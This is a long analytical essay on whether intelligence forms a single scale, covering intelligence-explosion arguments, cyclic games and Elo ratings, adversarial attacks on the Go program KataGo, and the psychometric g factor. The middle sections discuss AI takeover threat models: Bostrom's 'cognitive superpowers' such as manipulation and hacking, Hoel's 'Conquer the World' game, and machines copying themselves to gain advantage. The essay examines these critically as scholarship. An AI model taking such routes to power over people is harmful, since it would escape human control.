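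We care about machines that can do science or create weapons, but most of these abilities (H) don't improve themselves. They will explode only if they rise with one that does (G). Chalmers thinks this link is more plausible for doing science than for being happy. He adds that the argument needs the link to hold only for one type of mind that we could build, not for all possible minds. G also only has to go with the ability to *create* systems that have H, so a machine that negotiates badly might still design one that negotiates well.

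This improves on Good's argument, and Bensinger finds it more plausible than Bostrom's. But it still needs a scale, now for programming ability instead of minds, and "proportionate" means nothing unless that scale has a unit. Chalmers himself warns that if the original argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, because relabeling the levels can turn explosive growth into steady growth.

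Programming ability may not be a single thing either. Bensinger suggests that it could break down into searching for code that meets certain requirements and testing the code once found. But it is much easier to measure than intelligence, because one can give two programs the same piece of software to write and measure in hours how long each takes. Somebody has to choose the software, but that is a narrower choice than deciding what minds are for, which a measure of intelligence would require.

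H can also grow more slowly than "explode" suggests. Suppose H rises by one point whenever G grows tenfold. This satisfies Chalmers's third assumption, but a machine that became a million times better at programming would gain only six points of H.

### Would the growth last?

A single scale for intelligence would not settle whether machine intelligence will keep growing. Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the claims about growth in forecasts of superintelligence.

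Chalmers supports the idea that better designers build proportionately better machines with the example of Alan Turing. He says Turing was only a little better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

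Later discoveries are usually harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Chalmers considers a similar slowdown in machines, where a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation would be smarter than the last, but the compounded gain would never exceed about 21%.

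Thorstad also warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep so far. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026. United Nations projections from 2019 show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example shows that a forecast needs a reason for growth to continue as well as a measure of that growth. It doesn't show that machine intelligence will level off at any particular height, and a plateau far above human intelligence would be little comfort.

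Bensinger accepts that "how intelligent will it be?" is a poor question, and he puts five others in its place:

1. Will the first superintelligent AI come from systems that improve themselves?
2. If so, how much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that makes it easier to improve that same ability?
3. Will early advances speed up later ones, or will progress keep stalling?
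4. Will other abilities that we care about improve as well, or lag far behind?
5. How long will it all take: decades, months or hours?

One can work on all five without giving any machine an overall score. They also make it easier to see what people disagree about. Thorstad, for example, expects progress to slow, whereas pluralists have more reason to doubt that improvements in programming will spread to everything else.

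But Bensinger doesn't want to ban the word "intelligence". He imagines a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago who notices that writing preserves good ideas and that good ideas lead to better ones. The merchant predicts that if writing spreads, "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. No such quantity exists, yet the merchant has a better idea of the future than neighbours who expect nothing to change. That seems right, but the merchant could not have said whether the rise would take fifty years or five thousand, and Bostrom's forecast is partly about how long we will have.

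### Better at what brings power

Bostrom lists several "cognitive superpowers", including strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. The most worrying claim about superintelligence is also the least demanding, since it says only that a machine far ahead of us in a few of these would matter a great deal, whatever its other scores were. Bostrom also expects self-improving machines to develop widely useful abilities first. They would learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because engineering is useful for almost any goal.

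Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page titled *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, they answer that intelligence is not a single number. They agree that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power and that progress can hit bottlenecks. But animal intelligence isn't a single number either, they say, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. They argue that machines could have limitations and still be just as far ahead of us.

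Humans' lead over chimpanzees is a better example of a lead in power than of dominance in every ability. Alexander remarked that humans don't surpass chimpanzees in every way, but that this doesn't change which species runs the zoos. One mind can therefore be far more powerful than another without being better at everything. The example doesn't show that there is room for a similar gap above humans, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that brains have biological limits that machines don't share.

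Davis doubts that power follows from intelligence in this way. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans an enormous increase in power. Davis replies that much larger increases over the earlier history of animals had no such effect. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice, and perhaps a supercomputer will stand in the same relation to us.

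The elephant is a weak example, because brain size is not an ability, and nobody has shown that elephants are far better than mice at strategy or technology. Davis's point about history is stronger, and suggests that power depends on a few particular abilities and may arrive suddenly when an animal acquires them. If so, a machine could become much more capable in general yet gain little power, or gain a lot from one modest advance.

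Bensinger answers that Bostrom cares about intelligence only as the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future. Other kinds of intelligence may exist, but they matter less for safety. This makes it nearly true by definition that intelligence brings power. But a high score on any ordinary test is then no longer proof of intelligence, so one has to show separately that machines are acquiring this practical ability.

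Speed is the clearest case, since everyone agrees on how to measure it. Bensinger imagines a community of artificial scientists who are no better than human ones except that they think a million times faster. They could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. Davis had objected that running faster only saves time, because a slow machine can do whatever a fast one can if you are willing to wait. This is true, but saving time matters in most contests because rivals don't wait. The forum post suggests that a company with a potion that made its employees work ten times faster would take over the world unless its rivals got the potion too.

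However, thinking is only part of science. Thorstad points out that speeding up only nine tenths of a process, however much, makes the whole process at most ten times faster. If a tenth of a scientist's working time goes on waiting for cells to grow or for someone to build equipment, and the fast scientists must wait just as long, their 115 years of progress would take eleven and a half years instead of an hour. Bensinger acknowledges that a discovery might require a huge particle accelerator, which would give people more time to notice and regulate what the machines were doing. A tenfold advantage over every human laboratory would still be very large.

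### Games that nobody can win

Erik Hoel goes further than Davis. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he grants more than dominance by supposing that someone builds a machine a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem we deal with. He still wouldn't worry, because intelligence is only one of the things that decide a contest.

In a chess game against this machine with equal pieces, even the best human could hope for a draw at most. If the machine had only its king and pawns, Hoel, who says he has little practice at chess, thinks he could beat it easily. In StarCraft, a computer game where players gather resources and build armies, he thinks delaying the machine's start by 30 seconds would probably be enough for very good human players to beat it consistently. He gives no test results for this, but the general point hardly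 needs any, because some positions have no winning move for even a very intelligent player to find.

Hoel then describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to take over the planet without dying. He says no strategy can reliably win it, because humanity has the numbers and the resources and is too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. He asks how a machine that can't forecast next week's weather could conquer the world.

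This is a more practical objection than Klimenko and Klimenko's theorem that no algorithm beats every opponent, because the winning opponent in their proof first reads the machine's code, while Hoel's human needs only a big enough head start. Hoel is right that superior ability does not guarantee victory, so it does not follow that a machine would control the world simply because it was smarter than us.

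Hoel's conclusion depends heavily on the starting position. He gives the machine one unit and lets humanity cover the rest of the map. But software can copy itself, and Bostrom lists easy copying and shared goals among the advantages machines would have over us. One of Hoel's readers pointed out that you don't need to predict the weather if your plan works in any weather. Another thought it more likely that people would hand decisions to machines voluntarily, because the machines were better at making them. That would reduce the disadvantage Hoel gives the machine at the start.

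Conquering the world is also a very high standard. The program that can break into almost any computer but can't follow a recipe would probably lose Hoel's game, because ruling a planet takes more than its one strong ability. It could still shut down hospitals and power stations without a high overall score or a lead in anything else.

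## How cyclic real games are

Hoel's examples gave one side a head start. When both sides start level, the better player should usually win, if there is one. Dice, gearwheels and halves of chess positions show that cycles are possible, but people designed each example to produce one. To find out how common cycles are in games people play, researchers need large tables of results and a way to measure how much of each table a simple ranking explains.

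### What Elo ratings assume

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess player, devised the ratings that bear his name. If A's rating is r_A and B's is r_B, A's expected score in a game against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. Players with equal ratings should each score 50%. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. After each game, the system changes both ratings in proportion to how far the result differed from the prediction. Beating a much stronger opponent therefore earns many points, and beating a weak one earns hardly any.

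Since each player has a single number, the formula can never predict a cycle. It also fixes the odds for every pairing, because rating gaps add and so the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, A should beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, point out that additivity is a stronger assumption than transitivity. If A beat C only 60% of the time, there would be no cycle, but no three ratings would fit all the results.

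You can calculate Elo ratings from any table of results, even when the ratings are useless for predicting those results. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest between each pair, although one always beats the other. Whether chess players can be ranked on a single scale therefore depends on how well their Elo ratings predict results, not on the fact that they have ratings.

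### Separating skill from cycles

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) and *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind measured what ratings miss by splitting a payoff matrix into the transitive part that ratings can explain and the cyclic part left over.

Suppose a beats b by 3 points, b beats c by 3 points, and a and c draw. Each player's rating is the average of their row in the table of winning margins.

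| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | +3 | 0 | 1 |
| b | −3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| c | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 |

The difference between two ratings is the predicted margin, so a should beat c by 2. Subtracting the predictions from the results gives the cyclic part.

| Match | Result | Prediction | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| b against c | +3 | +1 | +2 |
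| c against a | 0 | −2 | +2 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, in which each player beats the next by 2 points, as in rock-paper-scissors. To compare the two parts, we can square the numbers in each column and add them up. The sums are 18 for the results, 6 for the predictions and 12 for the cycle, so the cycle accounts for two thirds of the variation. When the table contains chances of winning instead of points, the 2018 method first converts them to the logarithms of the odds, because differences in Elo ratings correspond to log odds.

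A game can have a large cyclic part and still have a best player. The three players in this example have a proper order, because player a never loses, player b beats c, and the results contain no closed chain of wins. The cyclic part only means that the margins don't add up in the way that ratings require. If a beat c by 1 point, the wins would be completely transitive, but a cyclic part would still remain. It would disappear only if a beat c by 6.

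### Spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that cycles mostly involve mediocre players, which would make them matter less. In the paper's spinning top, height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at that level. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything. It is narrow at the upper end because very strong players have few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit. It is wide in the middle because there are many ways of being fairly good. For example, a club player who has memorised one aggressive chess opening may beat a careful player who has never seen it, but lose to a weaker player who has.

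Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that complex games contain extremely long cycles. Their proof invents some very strange players:

1. Each player has an identity number and a copy of the same table, which lists who is supposed to win each pairing.
2. In the opening, each player uses its choice of moves as a code to spell out its number, and reads the opponent's number in the same way.
3. Both players look up their pairing in the table.
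4. The one who is supposed to lose then loses on purpose.

The table can contain any set of results, so it can include a cycle of every player. The length of the cycle depends on how much information two players can exchange while either could still win. In noughts and crosses, they can exchange enough to tell 47 players apart. In Go, each player can fill the 180 points on their own half of the board in any order, which allows a cycle of at least 2^1000 players, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

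Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody who wants to win plays like this. The proof still matters, because if nearly every complex game contains cycles somewhere, we learn little about a game by finding one. We need to know whether players who are trying to win also form cycles, and how good those players are.

To find out, the researchers created about 1,000 programs for each of eight board games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four, and versions of Go on boards three and four squares wide. The programs looked different numbers of moves ahead, and some of them tried to lose. For a ninth game, StarCraft II, the researchers used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's program AlphaStar. They then sorted the programs for each game into layers:

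1. Find the mixed strategy over all the programs that no single program can exploit.
2. Put every program that this mixture uses into the first layer.
3. Remove those programs, and repeat the process with the rest.

A program that always beats every other remaining program gets a layer to itself, so a game with no cycles or draws has one program per layer. Rock, paper and scissors share a layer, and a fourth move that lost to all three would be alone in the next. In all nine games, the layers were largest in the middle and became smaller toward both ends.

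This is good evidence that cycles become rarer among the strongest players of small games, but there is a simple reason to expect that. A program that searches a tiny board deeply enough plays perfectly or nearly so, and a perfect player can't be part of a cycle because nothing beats perfect play in these games. On a full-size Go board, with 361 points instead of 9 or 16, no program can search to the end of the game, and the best programs may still be far from perfect. The StarCraft results have a different problem, which the researchers mention. AlphaStar's trainers taught each new agent to beat the earlier ones, so the earliest agents lost to almost everyone, which helped give the results their pointed base.

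Even 1,000 programs are a tiny sample, since noughts and crosses alone has more than 10^567 strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues also calculated, without sampling, how long a cycle their coding trick could guarantee among noughts and crosses programs that look a given number of moves ahead. The guaranteed length fell rapidly as the programs looked further ahead.

Some games don't have this spinning-top shape. In Blotto, each player divides a number of soldiers among several battlefields, ten among five in the version tested, and wins every battlefield where they have more soldiers than the opponent. The layers kept growing as play improved, because good players have to be unpredictable about which battlefields they favour, and mixing more possibilities makes them harder to exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues reply that theorists created Blotto to study games, whereas people choose to play games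 in which practice helps. That seems right about games, but war and business did not arise from that kind of choice. Dividing limited forces among several fronts looks more like Blotto than like Go, so finding a spinning top among board games is weak evidence that war or business has one.

The experiments also tested when a program can learn by beating its predecessors. The researchers started with a group of the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest program that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled without ever reaching the best programs. Large enough groups nearly always reached them, except in a purely cyclic game, where no group size was enough. In a purely transitive game, a group of one was enough.

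Beating a large and varied group of predecessors is therefore much better evidence of progress than beating only the last champion.

### Cycles among human chess players

People may not play like programs that search a few moves ahead, so in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human games. They collected over a billion game records from two websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They then randomly sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month so that every month would count equally.

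They divided the players into bands by rating and treated each band as one player. They decided which of two bands beat the other by averaging the results of the games between them, giving equal weight to each band's games with White and with Black. They then counted the cycles of three that included each band and sorted the bands into layers, as in the earlier study.

Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and declined on either side. Sanjaya and colleagues found the same pattern on Lichess in every year from 2013 to 2020, and on the other site in 2019. Most players are rated in this range, and many complain online of being stuck there. The researchers suggest that cycles are part of the reason, because someone who learns to beat one style is still vulnerable to others. They recommend studying more varied openings.

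A billion games sound like overwhelming evidence, but three features of the method make the result much less certain.

Each band contains many people with different styles. If Anna's style beats Boris's, Boris's beats Clara's and Clara's beats Anna's, and all three have similar ratings, their games will fall within one band and the cycle will disappear. A cycle among bands would require something odd, such as players rated around 1500 beating those around 1520 but losing to those around 1480.

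Luck can also produce cycles. If three equally good players each play one game against each of the others, and no game is drawn, there are eight possible sets of results. Two of them are cycles, so a quarter of such groups will form a cycle by chance. Neighbouring bands are also nearly equal in strength. Under Elo, a player with a 10-point lead is expected to score only 51.4%, and if few games end in draws, distinguishing that from 50% with much confidence takes roughly 5,000 games. Sanjaya and colleagues counted any average above zero as a win, however small.

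Finally, when two bands had no games against each other, the researchers filled the gap with Elo's prediction, and results that follow Elo exactly can't form a cycle. There are fewer games at the top and bottom of the scale, so presumably more of the results there were predictions. Some of the narrowing at both ends may therefore come from the formula and not from chess. A good check would be to simulate the same number of games between players whose expected scores match Elo exactly, and count the cycles that still appear.

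The explanation for players getting stuck is also doubtful. In any large group, many players will have ratings near the middle, and most of them would stay there even if chess were completely transitive, because one player can gain points only when another loses them.

### Transitive games that Elo gets wrong

Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players instead of bands. They used more than 4.7 million Lichess games between a player rated at least 2400 and one rated at least 2200, and more than 1.7 million games from StarCraft II tournaments.

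Their method describes each player with two numbers instead of one. When the results are transitive, the numbers represent strength and consistency, and the stronger player is always the favourite. The more consistent a player is, the more reliably they beat weaker opponents and lose to stronger ones. The two numbers can also describe a cycle, so the method doesn't assume in advance that the results are transitive.

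Results between pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times were fully transitive. The pattern was less clear for pairs with fewer games, as we would expect if luck creates apparent cycles. StarCraft results were also mainly transitive, but less so than chess, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. This fits what experts say about the two games.

Bertrand and colleagues show that any table of results is a sum of patterns, at most one of which is transitive. They call a game transitive if its largest pattern is transitive, so the game may still contain smaller cycles. The finding also applies only to a small and very strong group, because strangers who meet online rarely play 80 games against each other. It doesn't contradict the claim that there are cycles among average players.

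Bertrand and colleagues also show that Elo can rank players wrongly even when there are no cycles. In their example, one player narrowly beats two others, and one of those two easily beats the other. The results might look like this if each pair played 100 games:

| Player | Wins against 1 | Wins against 2 | Wins against 3 | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| 2 | 45 | – | 95 | 140 |
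| 3 | 45 | 5 | – | 50 |

Player 1 beats everyone, and player 2 beats player 3. When all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks players by total score. Player 2 has the highest total, so Elo wrongly predicts that player 2 will beat player 1. Klimenko's guarantee that a stronger competitor never ranks below a weaker one in a transitive game doesn't rule this out, because it is based only on who wins each pairing, while Elo ratings also depend on by how much.

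Whether this is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. Someone betting on a match between the top two should back player 1, but a team captain who wants the most points over a season should pick player 2. "Best player" has two reasonable meanings here, even though the results contain no cycle.

Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the results in many of the tables from the spinning-top study and tried to predict the hidden results. On average, their method made smaller errors than Elo, with the largest improvement in cyclic games such as Blotto. So even when a game is transitive enough to rank its players, one number per player may still predict the odds badly.

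### A cycle among chess engines

Chess programs, called engines, are easier to study than people because they don't tire and can play thousands of games. Klimenko and Klimenko found a cycle among three of the strongest engines in June 2021, on a list kept by the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a group that tests engines against each other. Stockfish, ranked first, beat Fat Fritz, ranked second. Fat Fritz beat Houdini, ranked sixth, and Houdini beat Stockfish.

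Klimenko and Klimenko don't say how many games each pair played, so their example could be due to chance. CCRL warns that an engine's rating can fluctuate a lot early in testing, and advises people to check other lists too.

The margin between Stockfish and Fat Fritz was probably very small. According to the Stockfish team, Fat Fritz 2, which went on sale in 2021, was a copy of a recent version of Stockfish with minor modifications. In a match of 65,536 games, reported on Lichess, Stockfish 13 scored 51.5% against it. A match that long leaves no real doubt about which engine was better. But equally strong engines drew almost nine games in ten under those conditions, so few games were decisive. In a match of only 50 games, Stockfish would have finished level or behind about a third of the time.

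Houdini's win over Stockfish is much more surprising. Another list, SCCT (2021), put Stockfish 13 about 133 points above Houdini 6.03 after each engine had played 440 games. By Elo's formula, Stockfish should have scored about 68% against Houdini. At those odds, Houdini could win a four- or five-game match by luck, but almost certainly not a 50-game match.

Some CCRL matches are that long. A post in a forum thread called *Retrospect Match* mentions a 52-game match between older versions of the two engines, in which Stockfish won 49 games and drew 3. If Houdini won a match of that length in 2021, it must have been unusually good against Stockfish in particular, but a win in a very short match means little. We can't tell from ratings alone which explanation is right, because an engine can do better than a rival against other opponents and still lose to that rival.

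The cycle is more likely to be due to chance because Klimenko and Klimenko found it among the results of 12 leading engines, which form 220 groups of three. If luck alone turned one group in fifty into a cycle, there would be about four cycles. Showing that the cycle is real would require replaying all three matches with the same versions of the engines and hundreds or thousands of games in each.

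Even if the cycle was real, it doesn't seem to have lasted. *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (Kovaci) describes a hobbyist's match from 2026 in which Stockfish 18 had only a hundredth of Houdini's thinking time but won 41 games, lost 10 and drew 49. A lead of 31 wins in 100 games is very unlikely to be luck. This was a much newer Stockfish, so the match doesn't show who would have won in 2021, but an engine can evidently improve enough to become much stronger than an old rival.

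### The Go program that amateurs can beat

Go has produced a cycle that can't be explained by luck. KataGo is a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, and with its normal amount of search it is far stronger than the best human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. During training, the attacker could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

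Their first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go. Human players would have treated many of the attacker's stones as dead, so some Go players objected that these weren't real wins.

The researchers then made KataGo immune to this trick and retrained the attacker, which found a new attack unrelated to scoring. The attacker makes a small, secure group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses many stones at once. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo searched far more positions before each move, the attacker won less often, but it still won most of the games.

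Apart from this trick, the attacker plays badly, and human amateurs beat it easily. So KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. None of these contests is close, unlike those between Stockfish and Fat Fritz, and the attacker won far too many games for it to be luck.

People can also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo without computer help during play. Klimenko and Klimenko's theorems don't establish who can play the winning reply to a strong machine, but in this case a person could. However, a machine discovered the weakness, after people had played against superhuman Go programs for years without finding it.

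KataGo has been harder to repair than one might expect. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained a new attacker against each.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers | 81% |
| Training a new program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

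KataGo's developers had already adopted the first of these defences. Some of the defences worked against the old attacker, but as of that study, no version of KataGo could reliably withstand a newly trained one. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on capturing a ring, so KataGo had learned to recognise particular examples of the trick but not the general idea. A human player who had lost to the trick a few times would probably have done better.

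### Does strength remove cycles?

The Go results don't fit well with a spinning top that gets steadily narrower toward its tip. KataGo is stronger than any human, yet it is part of a cycle in which it beats amateurs, amateurs beat another program, and that program beats KataGo. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that KataGo is not at the tip, and that a strong enough program would escape every cycle because perfect play exists in Go, as it does in chess. But KataGo has a huge lead over people and is still not close enough to perfection, so a program can be far stronger than us and still have weaknesses we could exploit.

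KataGo's ordinary results would not have revealed this weakness. A rating reflects how a program does against the opponents it meets, and KataGo's opponents, including the copies of itself that it trained against, rarely built the positions it misjudges. The researchers had to train a program specifically to look for a weakness. Bertrand and colleagues' finding that elite chess is transitive has the same limitation. It shows that none of those players regularly exploits a weakness in a stronger one, but such weaknesses could still exist.

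Rock-paper-scissors provides some evidence on the other side, since the least exploitable program in Lanctot and colleagues' study lost very little even to an opponent trained against it. But a program in that game can always fall back on random play, whereas random moves in Go lose to almost anyone. So a Go program is safe only if it can handle every type of position an opponent could create, and a board with 361 points allows a great many.

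The ranking also depends on whether we are comparing fixed strategies or agents that can learn. The version of KataGo that lost these games could not learn from its defeats. If it had been able to study them between games, as a professional would, it might have escaped the cycle, although the failed repairs suggest that the attackers would have learned too.

KataGo is still better at Go than an amateur. It will win essentially every game against an amateur who doesn't know the trick, and it will do far better than an amateur would against almost any mixture of other opponents. But Go players can't infer from KataGo's rating that it will beat everyone rated lower. And if the attacker played only KataGo and a few amateurs, the attacker's rating would depend mostly on how often it played each of them.

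## Whether abilities rise together

KataGo plays Go far better than any human but still misjudges one type of position. A mind's performance can vary much more across many different tasks, and a single scale works well only if most minds perform at a similar level across them. Psychologists have studied how strongly people's abilities rise together for over a century, and researchers have since applied the same methods to animals and AI systems.

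### What a common factor measures

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked different. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, explained this pattern. Psychologists now use "g factor" for the statistical summary of these correlations, whatever causes them.

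One common way to find such a summary is principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. A researcher first rescales the scores on each test to have a variance of 1. The first principal component is then the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that captures as much of the total variation as possible.

Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3, which is fairly weak. The total variance is 10. Since the tests are all alike, the best sum weights them equally. The variance of the plain sum is 10 from the tests themselves, plus 0.3 for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different tests, or 37. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, so we divide by ten and get 3.7. The first component therefore carries 3.7 of the 10 units, and the general formula gives the same answer:

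(1 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 37%

Each of the other nine components accounts for 7%, or 63% in total. So weak correlations are enough to produce one component more than five times as large as any other.

The share also depends on the number of tests, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that number. At the same correlation of 0.3, five tests would give 44% and a hundred tests 31%. Even if the tests were unrelated, the first component would account for 20% of the variance among five tests and 10% among ten.

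With a factor of this size, we can rank only a few pairs of people by dominance. If the scores follow bell curves and the ten tests correlate at 0.3, then when we pick two people at random, one is ahead of the other on all ten about 7% of the time. That is far more than the 0.2% we would expect from unrelated tests, but it leaves more than nine pairs in ten unranked.

### What the human data show

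*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews evidence that, in people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance. Researchers have found this component in many populations and with many sets of tests. The g factors from test batteries that different psychologists built independently correlated at more than 0.95. People's g scores also help predict their education, health and performance at work.

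This is good evidence that a person's test results contain a stable common part, but not that this part is nearly everything. Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. That puts him in the top 1% of people, which is impressive for someone selected only for his chess. But tens of millions of people score that high, and hardly any of them could have challenged him at chess.

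It is also unclear what g is. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the first component of a set of test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity in the mind that causes people to do well or badly on all the tests. Almost everyone accepts psychometric g, but several theories explain it without psychological g.

The oldest is Godfrey Thomson's, from 1916. For example, the mind might consist of 1,000 small, unrelated processes, each strong in some people and weak in others. If each test used 300 of them, chosen at random, any two tests would share about 90, and their scores would correlate at about 0.3. The first component of ten such tests would account for 37% of the variance, as in the calculation above, even though there is no general ability in this example. The ten tests would also use about 97% of the processes. Two separate batteries would therefore measure nearly the same total,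 so their close agreement doesn't count against Thomson's explanation.

In a theory that Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, abilities strengthen one another as a child grows up. A child with a good memory learns more words, so they read more and pick up facts and ways of reasoning from books. Abilities that start out unrelated become correlated because they help one another develop. In Kovacs and Conway's 2016 process overlap theory, many tests depend on a few shared processes, such as keeping attention on a task, as well as on processes of their own. Someone with poor attention will do badly on most tests, however good their other processes are.

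These theories predict similar correlations in people but different results in machines. If one capacity causes all the others, building more of it into a machine improves the others too. If g comes from human childhood, or from processes that human tests happen to share, a machine built and trained in another way might have a different general factor or none.

### Gardner and Gould

The psychologist Howard Gardner rejected g as a description of the mind. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he proposed several separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligence as well as the linguistic and logical kinds that schools test. He pointed to people who lose one ability through brain damage and keep the rest, and to prodigies who excel at only one thing.

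Such cases show that one ability can be much stronger than another in the same person, but not that abilities are usually unrelated. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested this in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of eight intelligences on Gardner's list. Scores on the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all depended substantially on a common factor, g, and scores on the musical and bodily tests depended on it much less. Gardner has long objected that ordinary tests favour people who are good with language and logic, whatever the tests are meant to measure. The result also partly supports him, because g was weakest for the abilities that IQ tests leave out. Whether music and dance count as intelligence is partly a matter of definition, and g looks more general when they are left out.

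The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made two objections in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). One was that psychologists had treated a mathematical summary as a real thing. The first component always exists if tests correlate, as Thomson's imaginary mind illustrates, so finding it doesn't prove that it measures anything in the head. Gould was right about this, and defenders of psychometric g can agree.

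His other objection was that the correlations can be summarized in other ways. A point on a map can be located by its distance north and east of a town, or by its distance northeast and northwest. Similarly, a statistician can replace one general factor and some smaller ones with a set of equal factors, such as verbal, spatial and numerical ability, that fit the correlations just as well. L. L. Thurstone had done this in the 1930s.

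The usual reply is that Thurstone's abilities are themselves correlated. People with high verbal ability tend to have high spatial ability too, so a second analysis, of the abilities themselves, finds g again. In a large 1993 survey of such studies, John Carroll arrived at a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge in the middle, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. This hierarchy counters Gould's claim that g disappears under a different description. But two people with the same g can still have quite different profiles of broad abilities.

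### Other species

Researchers have reported something like g in mice, dogs and several primates, and in some studies of birds, according to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*. We wouldn't expect this if g came only from schooling and written tests. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) found signs of it in cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, reports that a common factor explains between 30% and 60% of the variation in recent animal studies.

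Those figures resemble the human ones, but animal studies tend to be small, and small studies can produce such figures by chance. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* gives the usual mark of a g factor as a first component that explains more than 30% of the variance. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of 19 AI models on five tests, to destroy any real correlation, the first component still explained at least 41% of the variance about one time in twenty. The odds would be roughly the same with 19 mice and five tasks, so a figure of 35% from a study of that size would be weak evidence of a g factor.

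A common factor may also appear because many of the tasks researchers give animals involve learning to link a signal with food. An animal that forms such links quickly will do well on all of these tasks, so the analysis will show a general factor even if that is the animal's only relevant talent. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in 2017 and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. But they wanted further tests before anyone treated the statistical factor as general intelligence, especially in primates.

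Not every study finds that abilities rise together. *A Modular Mind* reanalysed results from individual apes and monkeys of seven species. Task type and species both affected performance, but differences between individuals explained very little of the variation. The study concluded that primate minds are at least partly made up of separate, specialised abilities.

Most of this research compares members of one species, so it doesn't show whether a raven is more intelligent than a dog. Alexander, citing work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and others, says that general ability across species depends fairly directly on how many neurons an animal has. This supports roughly ranking chimpanzees above cows and cows above frogs. A species can still be unusually good at one task, like Kelly's squirrel, which remembers where it left thousands of acorns.

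The best-known case of an animal beating people at a memory task is that of Ayumu, a young chimpanzee. In a study published in 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed him five numerals scattered over a screen for about a fifth of a second, then covered them with white squares. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. He got about 80% of the trials right, compared with about 40% for a group of university students.

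But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the same task and found that they became as accurate as Ayumu. So the original result doesn't prove that chimpanzees have better memory of this kind than humans. It is still remarkable that a chimpanzee can keep up with trained adults, who are far better at other mental tasks.

### Common factors in AI benchmarks

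AI researchers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. We can look for a common factor in the models' scores the same way we do in people's scores on mental tests.

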